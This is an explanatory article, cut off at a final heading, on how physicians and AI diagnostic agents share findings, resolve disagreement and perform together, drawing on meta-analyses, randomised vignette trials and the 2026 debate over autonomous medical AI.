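# Joint decisions between a person and an AI agent: exchanging findings, checking reasoning and resolving diagnostic disagreement

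## What it means for a person and an AI agent to decide together

A person and an AI agent decide together when they work on the same case and must reach one shared conclusion. The agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model (a program that learns from text to produce text), that can read documents, reach its own conclusion and answer questions about it. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science study how such a pair should work. The problem is difficult largely because the two rarely have the same information and abilities.

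In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman comes to a clinic after three weeks of growing breathlessness. The doctor hears crackles at the base of both lungs and sees a bulging neck vein and swelling in both ankles. The doctor diagnoses heart failure and puts its probability at 70%. An AI agent has had no contact with the patient but has read her whole record. The record includes a normal heart ultrasound from four months ago and a repeat prescription for nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic she has taken daily for most of a year to prevent bladder infections. Long-term use can damage the lungs, which also causes breathlessness and crackles. The agent puts the probability of drug-induced lung injury at 65% and that of heart failure at 20%.

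The crackles, the vein, the ultrasound and the antibiotic prescription are findings, meaning observations that bear on the diagnosis. Heart failure and lung injury are the conclusions that the doctor and the agent draw from them, and the percentages are their confidence in those conclusions. If they exchange only conclusions, the agent never learns about the vein and the doctor never learns about the prescription. Exchanging confidence as well hardly helps, because the doctor's diagnosis would win narrowly, 70% to 65%, even though the doctor might well revise that 70% after seeing the prescription.

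### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the AI is a tool. The doctor asks the agent to find the last heart ultrasound, or to list the drugs that can cause crackles, and then reasons alone. The agent never diagnoses the patient, so the two have no diagnostic disagreement to resolve.

When an AI agent offers a diagnosis and the doctor chooses whether to accept it, the agent is acting as an adviser. Psychologists study this arrangement with a set-up called the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it in three steps, in which the person records a prediction, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final decision. The difference between the person's two answers measures how far the advice moved them. Many experiments skip the first step. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 studies from 2013 to mid-2023, counted 131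 sequences of interaction. In 67 of them the AI's answer appeared together with the case, and in 28 it appeared only after the person had given their own. In only six did the AI guide the user through a dialogue. The review's search ended before most of the work with conversational language models, so dialogue has presumably become more common since.

The line between tool and adviser is blurrier in practice than on paper. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, had two human reviewers and six language models classify the registry records of 15 clinical trials. The consensus labelled the AI a tool in all 15, yet in 13 the AI produced its output first and a person then decided, which is closer to advice. (They chose the 15 for variety and let a trial carry several labels, so these counts are no estimate of how common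 each arrangement is.)

The doctor and the agent can also each make an independent assessment, which means forming and recording a judgement before seeing the other's. A rule then combines the two into one answer. The simplest rule is averaging, which in the invented case gives a 45% probability of heart failure, but neither side learns why the other differed. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands; if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

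Finally, the two can question each other before concluding. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, observe that a person and an AI often agree on part of the reasoning, but the usual interface only lets the person accept or reject the whole recommendation. In their design, both sides break the decision into dimensions and state how much each one counts for or against the conclusion. They then discuss the dimensions on which they differ, and either side may revise its view. Ma and colleagues tested the design on predicting whether a graduate school would admit an applicant, with research ability as one possible dimension. They recommend it mainly for cases that are hard for both sides, since discussion may add nothing where one side is already very good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested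 a similar design in medicine, in which the system sets the doctor's and the AI's assessments side by side and critiques both.

An assessment is mutual when both sides judge the case and each can correct the other's judgement. A tool makes no judgement, while an adviser makes one but doesn't revise it in light of what the doctor has seen at the bedside, so only the doctor's judgement can be corrected. Under a combining rule, both judgements count towards the outcome and the decision is joint to that extent, but neither side examines the other's reasons. Only mutual questioning fully meets the definition. It is not necessarily the best of the four arrangements, because two judges who talk can pass on mistakes as easily as findings, and a rule that keeps them apart prevents this.

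### Three baselines

A study of a pair needs three scores on the same cases: the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Most studies report only the scores for the person alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, and only 171 of those comparisons included a score for the AI alone.

Their measure is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. Pairs scored 0.53 higher than unaided people, a medium-sized effect, but 0.35 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same three researchers, had found the same pattern across 370 comparisons, mostly with older systems that were not generative. Pairs in that study scored 0.64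 higher than people alone and 0.23 lower than the better of the two.

Complementary performance, where the pair is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, is a stronger result than beating the unaided person, because copying the AI's answers cannot produce it. Suppose that a doctor alone is right in 70% of cases, an AI in 90%, and the pair in 80%. The pair is ten points more accurate than the doctor, but a doctor who copied the AI's answer every time would have gained twenty. A pair can therefore outperform the unaided person even if the person contributed nothing or did harm. Physicians working with a language model have scored below the model alone.

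Where law or professional rules forbid the AI to decide by itself, the realistic alternative to the pair is the unaided doctor, so a ten-point improvement over the doctor justifies using the pair. Studies should still include the AI's own score, because without it nobody can tell how much accuracy is lost by forbidding the AI to decide alone.

Diagnostic studies are more likely than those in the field as a whole to compare clinicians using AI with both the clinicians alone and the AI alone, but many still don't. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found 67 diagnostic ones that compared clinicians with and without AI. Of these, 36 also reported results for the AI alone. About 86% of the 140 studies reported favourable results, but often against the easier baseline, and sometimes on measures such as user acceptance.

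The pooled figures need some caution too. For *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. The experiments that scored the AI alone may differ systematically from those that did not. Results also vary so much between experiments that the average predicts little about any particular clinic.

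### What the two sides can disagree about

"The doctor and the AI disagree" can describe at least four situations, and a remedy for one is often useless for another.

A doctor and an AI agent may disagree over a finding. The doctor might doubt that the ultrasound was really normal, perhaps because the image was poor. Someone then has to look at the scan again or repeat it, because debate will not settle the question. They may also disagree because only one of them has a particular finding. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, stress how often a clinician and an AI draw on different evidence, with the clinician relying on the patient's appearance and worries and the AI on scans and data from similar patients. They can resolve this kind of disagreement by sharing the missing finding.

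The person and the agent may accept the same finding but disagree about what it implies. For example, a doctor and an agent may agree that a patient's ankles are swollen, but the doctor takes this as a sign of heart failure, while the agent attributes it to amlodipine, a blood-pressure tablet in the patient's record that commonly causes swelling. Exchanging reasons would help them more than examining the ankles again. Ideally, those reasons would include a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the sign occurs in people with heart failure than in people without it.

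A person and an AI agent who agree on the findings and what they mean can still disagree about how likely a diagnosis is, because they began with different estimates. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a disease after a finding equal the odds before it multiplied by the finding's likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 4, a doctor who began at even odds ends at 4 to 1, or 80%, while an agent that began at 1 to 4 ends at even odds, or 50%. Both have reasoned correctly, so they need to ask which starting rate fits this clinic's patients and how well each one's past estimates have matched the outcomes.

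The last kind of disagreement is over what to do next. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old whose doctor suspects a stomach or bowel complaint and plans outpatient follow-up, while the hospital's AI system flags a probable cardiac event and advises admission. The doctor and the AI may be able to agree on what to do without agreeing on the diagnosis. If missing a cardiac event is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary admission, admission is the better choice whenever the probability of a cardiac event exceeds 1 in 20. A doctor who estimates that probability at 10% and an AI that estimates it at 60% should then both favour admission, and can leave the diagnosis open until the tests come back.

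A person and an AI agent can also agree on the facts but disagree about what to do. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma build their paper around a hypothetical case of a 75-year-old woman with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to monitor her without medication. Both options are cautious, since blood thinners reduce the danger from the clot and monitoring avoids adding to the risk of bleeding. More data on the clot would not settle the disagreement, but the patient's own view of the risks might, as might a compromise such as a short course of treatment. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can handle every disagreement. This is persuasive for treatment but less so for diagnosis, where a later test often shows who was right and can therefore show whether a fixed procedure works.

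Agreement also deserves some suspicion. When the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, each seems to confirm the other, and the doctor becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Pozzi and colleagues, following earlier work by Rosenbacke and colleagues, discuss this as "false confirmation". A procedure that calls for a second look only after a disagreement will miss it. Agreement is also common. Across the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, which ranged from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews, the person and the AI initially agreed in about two-thirds of cases.

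### Ways of responding badly to the other side

Anchoring means being swayed by a judgement one has already seen. A doctor who reads "lung injury, 65%" before examining the patient may listen for crackles and pay less attention to the neck. The agent can also be anchored if the text it receives includes the doctor's diagnosis.

Deference goes further, with one side adopting the other's conclusion because of its source, without weighing the case. This fits the philosopher Keren's definition of authority, cited by Pozzi and colleagues, in which an authority's word is more than one further piece of evidence because it gives the listener a reason to disregard the other evidence. A doctor who rules out heart failure because "the agent has read everything" is deferring, unlike one who rules it out after learning about the antibiotic, even though both reach the same final diagnosis.

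Over-reliance means adopting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right, whatever the person's motive. Public worry centres on over-reliance, but Berger and colleagues also found plenty of under-reliance. People who disagreed with a correct AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while those who were right when the AI was wrong kept their own answer 80% of the time. People in these experiments mostly stuck to their original answers, whether or not the AI was right.

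Calibration would let each side know how seriously to take the other's confidence. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the diagnoses they rate as 70% likely prove correct. The doctor's 70% and the agent's 65% are comparable only if both judges meet this standard. A well-calibrated judge can still lack skill, because someone who gives every breathless patient the clinic's average rate of heart failure among such patients is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which of them are more likely to have it.

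### Why the evidence is mostly medical, and what written cases omit

Diagnosis suits this kind of experiment because researchers can often score all three baselines against a reference standard, such as a biopsy or an expert panel. The stakes are also high, and regulators expect a human to oversee the machine. Diagnosis dominates the research partly because of where reviewers search. Healthcare was the largest field in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, with 26 of 108 entries, and the reviewers note that they deliberately searched a medical database.

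Many experiments with language models use vignettes, written case descriptions that stand in for a live patient. Everett and colleagues, who used six, acknowledge the limitations. A vignette supplies the history, examination findings and test results, but in practice a clinician has to take the history, examine the patient and choose the tests. Language models have also trained on large amounts of text that includes similar structured cases, which may inflate their performance. And six cases are a narrow sample of the problems patients bring to a clinic.

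Vignettes are also a limited test of joint decisions because they usually give both sides the same page. Neither side has a finding that the other lacks, and neither can go back and check whether the neck vein really bulges. Such studies can therefore show how a pair handles disagreements over what findings imply and how likely a diagnosis is, but they reveal little about the exchange of findings, which would have mattered most in the invented case. The score for "the AI alone" also depends partly on a clinician, who had already gathered and written up everything that the AI read. Data on outcomes for actual patients are even scarcer, and Strong and colleagues found that relatively few of their 140 studies measured any.

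## When a pair can do better than its better member

A pair that picks one of two answers can do better than its better member only by picking well when the answers differ. How much the pair can gain, and how hard that is to achieve, depends on which cases each member gets right.

Suppose a doctor and an AI agent independently diagnose the same 100 patients, and later tests show who was right.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
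|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 68 | 7 |
| Doctor wrong | 19 | 6 |

The doctor alone scores 75 and the AI alone scores 87. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 94, because both were wrong on only six cases. The pair can therefore solve at most seven more cases than the AI alone, the seven that only the doctor got right.

No real pair chooses perfectly. Let *a* be the share of the 19 cases in which the pair adopts the AI's correct answer, and *h* the share of the 7 in which it keeps the doctor's. If the pair also keeps the answer whenever both are right, it scores 68 + 19*a* + 7*h*. The AI alone scores 68 + 19, so the pair does better only if

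7*h* > 19(1 − *a*)

The left side counts the AI mistakes that the doctor corrects, and the right side counts the correct AI answers that the doctor overrules. If the pair is to do better than the AI alone, a doctor who corrects all seven mistakes can overrule at most six correct answers. A doctor who corrects four can overrule at most three, so must accept the AI's answer in at least 16 of the 19 cases where only the AI is right.

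The doctor has to do this without seeing the table. One of the two is right in each of 26 disagreements, and in 19 of them it is the AI. A doctor with nothing more to go on should give way every time, which produces a score of 87 and makes the doctor redundant. To improve on that, the doctor must be right in more than half of the disagreements where they hold out, despite being right in only 27% of the 26. Rearranging the inequality gives *h*/(1 − *a*) > 19/7, where the left side is a likelihood ratio that treats the doctor's holding out as a diagnostic sign. The doctor must therefore be more than 2.7 times as likely to hold out when right as when wrong.

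People in experiments have fallen well short of that. *Beyond AI advice* reports that people switched to a correct AI 34% of the time and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. At those rates, the pair in the example scores 68 + 6.5 + 5.6, or about 80, which is five higher than the doctor and seven lower than the AI. The ratio is 0.80/0.66, or about 1.2. The rates come from other tasks, so the 80 is only an illustration.

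A better AI makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose a new version corrects four of the seven mistakes that the doctor used to catch, and three of the six that both used to make. The AI now scores 94 and the doctor still scores 75. Only the doctor is right in 3 cases, and only the AI in 22. The required ratio rises from 2.7 to 7.3, so a doctor who catches two of the three remaining mistakes can overrule only one correct answer if the pair is to beat the AI. In general, the ratio is the gap in accuracy divided by the share of cases that only the doctor gets right, plus 1. An improving AI usually both widens the gap and shrinks that share.

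A pair has more to gain when the person and the AI tend to be wrong on different cases, a tendency called error complementarity. Their accuracy scores alone don't determine how much they can gain. If the AI were also right in all 75 cases the doctor got right, the doctor could add nothing. If the two were never wrong on the same case, the pair could score 100 by always choosing whichever answer was right.

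The arithmetic also assumes that both answers are fixed. A doctor and an agent who talk might find the right diagnosis in one of the six cases that both missed, or talk each other out of a correct diagnosis in one of the 68. If the doctor tells the agent about a bulging neck vein, the agent's answer may change before anyone has to choose between the two.

### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is the main evidence on how often real pairs meet the condition. The researchers searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept only those that scored the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. This left 106 experiments from 74 of the 5,126 papers they found.

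The pairs scored 0.23 below their better member on average, but that average combines two opposite results. Where people outscored the AI, the pair beat the people alone by 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.66). Where the AI outscored people, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71), although it still beat the people alone by 0.74.

In more than 95% of these systems, the AI gave its input and the person then decided. The researchers suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on every task. People sorting pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have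 scored by copying its answers.

Stubbornness probably explains part of the split too. If the doctor in the 100-case example had scored 87 and the AI 75, the switching rates from *Beyond AI advice* would give the pair about 86. The pair would then score one point below its better member instead of seven, because keeping one's own answer does little harm when that answer is usually right. But stubbornness cannot produce a gain like the nine points on the bird pictures, which required people to recognise many of the cases in which the AI was right and they were wrong.

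*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* also found a loss of 0.27 on tasks where people chose between set options and a gain of 0.19 on creative tasks, though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Diagnosis resembles the first kind of task more than the second. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that pairs would do better if each side handled only the parts of a task it was clearly better at, but only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, too few to test the idea.

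Nobody randomly assigned pairs to have a stronger person or a stronger AI, so the experiments where the person was stronger may differ in other ways from those where the AI was stronger, such as whether the participants were doctors or online crowdworkers.

In *AutoAnalysis*, one of two later syntheses, Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar deficit for generative AI in almost entirely different studies. The estimate comes from 54 experiments, and leaving out eight outliers shrinks the deficit from 0.35 to 0.20. Pairs that divided the work did better than those that did not, which fits the earlier suspicion, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they tested many such features separately and the features overlap.

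The other synthesis disputes the pessimistic reading. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn when the AI was wrong. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Pairs scored 0.30 above their better member when people received both feedback and the AI's explanations, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. With explanations but no feedback, pairs scored 0.31 below their better member (−0.48 to −0.11).

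The first of those figures rests on just 24 comparisons, and none of the experiments varied feedback at random, so this evidence is only suggestive, though it fits the 100-case example. People can hardly learn when to hold out against an AI if they never find out who was right. Berger and colleagues add that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. Clinics often have only that kind, since a doctor may hear months later, or never, whether a diagnosis was correct.

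### Physicians who had GPT-4 and scored below it

The best-known clinical example is a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on actual patients. All the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked these answers without knowing which group they came from.

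Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial found no clear benefit. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% over three runs of the six vignettes, which the researchers had not expected.

A physician who had pasted each vignette into GPT-4 and copied out a good reply would presumably have scored close to 92%. The trial can't show why the physicians with GPT-4 scored lower. They may have rejected good answers, which would be under-reliance. Or they may never have received good answers, since they had no training in how to question the model, whereas the researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds. These explanations call for different remedies. The trial did not record the physicians' answers before they consulted GPT-4, so nobody can calculate *a* and *h*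 for them.

The 92% is a mark for written reasoning, not the share of patients whom GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. It comes from only 18 answers, and such marking may favour a model that readily writes long lists of reasons. Goh and colleagues caution against taking the result as support for unsupervised diagnosis, since clinicians had prepared the vignettes. But the trial showed that giving physicians access to a strong model is not enough to make a strong pair. Later researchers, including Everett and colleagues, therefore began to test how the two should work together.

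### Combining answers without a conversation

The evidence looks very different when nobody has to decide whom to trust. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used a formula to combine diagnoses from physicians and language models. The physicians had already answered the cases on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on vignettes. The physicians and models never saw each other's answers.

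The data covered 2,133 vignettes and 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians, ranked by likelihood. The researchers gave the same vignettes to five models: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced all five. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses in order.

To combine the lists by computer, the researchers first had to match differently worded answers that meant the same disease. They standardised spelling, plurals and abbreviations, then looked for an exact match in SNOMED CT, a medical dictionary that gives all synonyms of a condition the same code. This worked for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, they used a language model trained on medical text to find the entry closest in meaning. When they tested this second method on diagnoses the first had already matched, the two agreed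 99.4% of the time.

The scoring rule gives a diagnosis 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the source. It then adds up the points from all the lists. Suppose that, for the breathless woman in the invented case, the doctor lists heart failure first and drug-induced lung injury second, while the agent lists lung injury first, pneumonia second and heart failure third. With equal weights, lung injury heads the combined list with 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 points, followed by heart failure with 1 + 1/3 = 1.33 and pneumonia with 1/2.

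The researchers set the weights by accuracy on one-fifth of the cases and tested them on the other four-fifths, repeating this with different divisions of the data. A source gained weight for each correct diagnosis, and gained more if the other sources had missed it. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many had answered only a few cases. Even with equal weights for every source, combined groups generally beat individual physicians and models.

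Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding a single physician's list still improved the results of each model alone and of all five combined. The gain was largest for the weakest model and smallest for the strongest, as expected from the 100-case example. Adding one model also helped both single physicians and groups of physicians. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little. Adding either of the two best models to a group helped more than adding another physician.

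These gains arise because physicians and models make different errors (error complementarity). The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, usually first. When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one less often than two models did when both were wrong. Wrong answers therefore tended to be spread across the thousands of possible diagnoses, while correct ones received points from several lists.

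If the doctor and the AI each gave only one answer, a formula with fixed weights would always choose the more accurate one's answer when they disagreed, and the pair would score 87 in the 100-case example. With ranked lists, a diagnosis that the doctor ranks first and the AI ranks second can outscore the AI's first choice. The formula therefore corrects some of the AI's mistakes without anyone having to spot them.

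Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit for ordinary practice, because editors chose the vignettes partly for their teaching value, so common and easy cases are probably scarce. They also caution that a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee the right treatment, and that adding up points can count the same evidence twice when the doctor and the model rely on the same line of the vignette. Two of the researchers co-founded the platform that supplied the data and have a financial interest in it. The researchers suggest testing a cheaper variant, a hybrid confirmation tree that also calls in a second physician when the first is unsure.

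In these data, physicians who performed worse than the models still knew things that improved the result. That makes it less likely that the losses in the meta-analyses happened because people had nothing to add. A likelier cause is the usual procedure, in which one person sees both answers and chooses between them.

### Whether the physician should have the last word

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), an essay proposing to take the physician out of the decision. The essay responded to a view associated with Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco. He had argued that physicians aided by AI would provide the best care, and that AI on its own would be medicine's economy class.

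Their argument has three steps. First, AI alone already equals or exceeds physicians at five cognitive tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. Second, when AI is consistently better than people, a physician who supervises it makes the results worse. A summary by the medical reference service epocrates, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), lists the 106-experiment meta-analysis and the 92% and 76% from Goh and colleagues among their evidence for this. They add that experts are especially prone to reject advice from algorithms. Third, they expect the gap to widen because AI is improving while physicians who rely on it lose their skills (quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*). They conclude that autonomous AI will probably be ready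 for some medical workflows by 2030, and perhaps for many.

They accept that physicians and AI work best together in radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians at reading scans. This exception is consistent with the rest of their argument, which applies only where the AI is clearly stronger.

Two of the four authors stand to gain if they are right. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which treats patients online with AI, and Vinod Khosla is an investor in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check how they chose their evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Epocrates notes that they set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But their 92% figure comes from GPT-4, which is also out of date. Nearly all of their evidence comes from vignettes and simulations.

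The argument depends on its second step. The 100-case example partly supports that step, because a better AI leaves the physician fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to wrongly overrule. But most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis involved older AI, many had no medical content, and few gave participants any chance to learn when to trust the AI. Zöller and colleagues also found that a physician's independent list improved every model, including those more accurate than the physician, which is evidence against a general claim that humans make a better AI worse. The evidence against giving the physician the last word is therefore stronger than the evidence against asking the physician at all.

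The American Medical Association, the largest professional body for US doctors, rejected the essay's conclusion. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians have to be involved, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an emergency department to leave them to a language model. He also argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. These objections concern what patients want and what care consists of, so they could be correct even if the essay is right about accuracy.

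Whyte's methodological objections address the essay more directly. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he objected that many of the studies were simulations rather than blinded trials, and that some did not support the thesis. He also cited research published in *Nature* in February 2026, in which most patients failed to communicate effectively with language models and so could not benefit from the models' knowledge. This is a serious problem for any plan in which the patient deals with the AI alone, but less of a problem if a clinician collects the findings and the AI makes the diagnosis. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old, and that the essay was a forecast for the next four years.

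Wachter's position lies between Emanuel's and the AMA's, though on diagnostic accuracy alone he is closer to Emanuel. He accepts that the human in a human–AI team sometimes makes the team's result worse. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he also agrees that AI will eventually learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary, which he says many had assumed would remain a human skill. He still finds the essay too optimistic about technology and thinks it neglects what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments.

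### Diagnoses by AI alone in 2026

The newest large result, Microsoft's study of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), supports the first step of the essay's argument. *Science* published the study on 22 October 2026. In MAI-DxO, several AI agents discuss a case in different roles. The system starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. It therefore has to decide what information to gather, which most vignette studies do not require.

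IBTimes UK reported in *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* that Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The tests the system ordered would have cost an estimated one-third to one-half as much as the physicians' tests.

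The size of the gap depends on the conditions. In an earlier version of the study, described in eWeek's *The Rise of the AI Doctor*, physicians scored 19.9% on the journal cases, but they had to work without reference books, digital tools or colleagues. The physicians in the *Science* study could look things up, but they were still generalists working on cases that a journal had published because they were hard. In practice, a generalist could refer such a patient to a specialist. The gap narrows from 47 points to 33 on the emergency cases, which are closer to everyday work.

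Even a 33-point gap would make it very hard for a physician with the last word to improve on the system. The scores don't show which cases each side got wrong, but if their errors were independent, only the physician would be right on roughly 9% of the emergency cases and only the system on roughly 43%. To improve on the system, the physician would have to be between four and five times as likely to keep their own answer in the first group as in the second. For the journal cases, they would have to be nearly nine times as likely. These ratios would be higher still if the physicians and the system tended to fail on the same hard cases.

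These results strengthen the case against a physician's veto when both sides have the same written information and the AI is this far ahead. They are much weaker evidence against a veto by a physician who has examined the patient. In the study, another AI agent answered the system's questions from existing records and could make up an answer when a record contained none, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. The same report notes that the dataset of emergency cases leaves out patients who went straight to intensive care, and that clinicians who reviewed 71 of the cases corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If the uncorrected cases contain similar errors, the study may have marked some correct answers wrong, for both the physicians and the system.

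Microsoft plans a further study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system directly and researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent physicians. That would give separate scores for the AI and the physicians on live patients. Testing whether they do better together would require a third group, in which physicians and the system work on the same patients and can share their findings.

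## Who assesses first, and how to keep the first assessments independent

Before a doctor and an AI agent compare conclusions, someone has to decide who assesses the patient first. The doctor can read the AI's assessment before forming their own, using the AI as a first opinion. Or the doctor can commit to an answer before reading the AI's, using the AI as a second opinion. The two can also work separately and reveal their answers only after both have recorded them.

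If the agent went first in the invented case, it could mention the nitrofurantoin while the woman was still in the room, and the doctor could ask her about it. The doctor would also write one answer instead of two. But the doctor would then examine her with lung injury in mind, so their judgement would no longer be a separate check on the agent's. A doctor who goes first avoids this, but then has to reopen a case they had already closed. The agent's judgement may still lose its independence, because people naturally explain what they think when they ask for a second opinion. Separate assessments keep both judgements independent, and they need not take much longer, since the agent can read the record while the doctor examines the patient.

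The 100-case example shows how letting the AI see the doctor's answer first can make their agreement less reliable. The doctor and the AI were both right on 68 cases and both wrong on six. If they named the same wrong disease in two of those six, they agreed in 70 cases and were right in 68 of them, or 97%. Suppose the AI had instead seen the doctor's answer first and adopted it in about half of the 30 cases where it would otherwise have disagreed: four of the seven that only the doctor got right, ten of the 19 that only the AI got right, and two of the four in which they were wrong in different ways. They would then have agreed in 86 cases and been right in 72 of them, or 84%. Shared mistakes, which no disagreement would expose, would have risen from two to 14.

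### A trial of both orders

Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first and as a second opinion in a randomised trial of 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training. The physicians enrolled from December 2024 to January 2025 and had an hour for up to six vignettes. The vignettes and marking scheme came from an earlier study by Goh and colleagues that found no clear benefit from GPT-4. This time, Everett's team customised GPT-4 with a long system prompt (a set of standing instructions) but did not retrain it.

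The 27 physicians in the first-opinion group pasted each vignette into the system and read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. The 43 in the second-opinion group first wrote their answers using their usual references, such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into the system, read its assessment, and kept or revised those answers.

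The system could also combine the two assessments in a table. Each row listed a candidate diagnosis, whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, and a short critique of the evidence for and against it. The second-opinion group was meant to see this table straight after the AI's assessment, while the first-opinion group could ask for it. Physicians in both groups could then question the system freely.

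In a trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 85% on average with the AI as a first opinion, 82% with it as a second opinion, and 75% with conventional resources only. Compared with conventional resources, scores were 9.9 points higher with AI first (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points higher with AI second (4.0 to 9.6). AI first scored 3.0 points higher than AI second (−1.7 to 7.6). The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so a modest advantage for AI first remains possible, though a large advantage for AI second looks unlikely.

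The 75% is the score of the second-opinion group's own first answers, before those physicians saw the AI, not the score of a separate control group. The 6.8-point gain therefore includes any improvement they would have made by looking at the case a second time without AI. Physicians who knew they could revise may also have tried less hard the first time. That effect was probably small, because unaided physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues, who had no second chance, scored about the same.

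The researchers marked 30 of the AI's assessments from the first-opinion group, five for each vignette. The AI's mean score was 87% and its median was 89.5%, which the paper's abstract rounds to 90%. The abstract compares this median with the physicians' means, which makes the gap look wider than it was, because a few poor answers lower a mean much more than a median. Comparing means, physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored two percentage points below the AI alone, not five. That difference was not statistically significant, but neither order produced complementary performance.

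The clearest difference between the orders was in what the researchers call clinically actionable decisions, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The first-opinion group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these (interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point on a four-point scale. The two groups did equally well at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. The difference favours AI first for the decisions that matter most to a patient, but the evidence is fragile. This was one of several secondary comparisons, and the researchers used a test that treats every case as independent, although each physician contributed about four. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval shows, and the lower end of the interval is already close to zero.

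After physicians in the second-opinion group saw the AI's opinion, their score for actionable decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). Eight cases went from no marks to full marks, while 11 of the 12 losses were of a single point. Across all the cases, the physicians gained 102 points and lost 13. Even a single lost point might reflect an important decision, and Everett and colleagues say that anyone deciding whether to deploy such a tool should know how often it makes decisions worse and how badly patients could be harmed.

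### The AI anchors too

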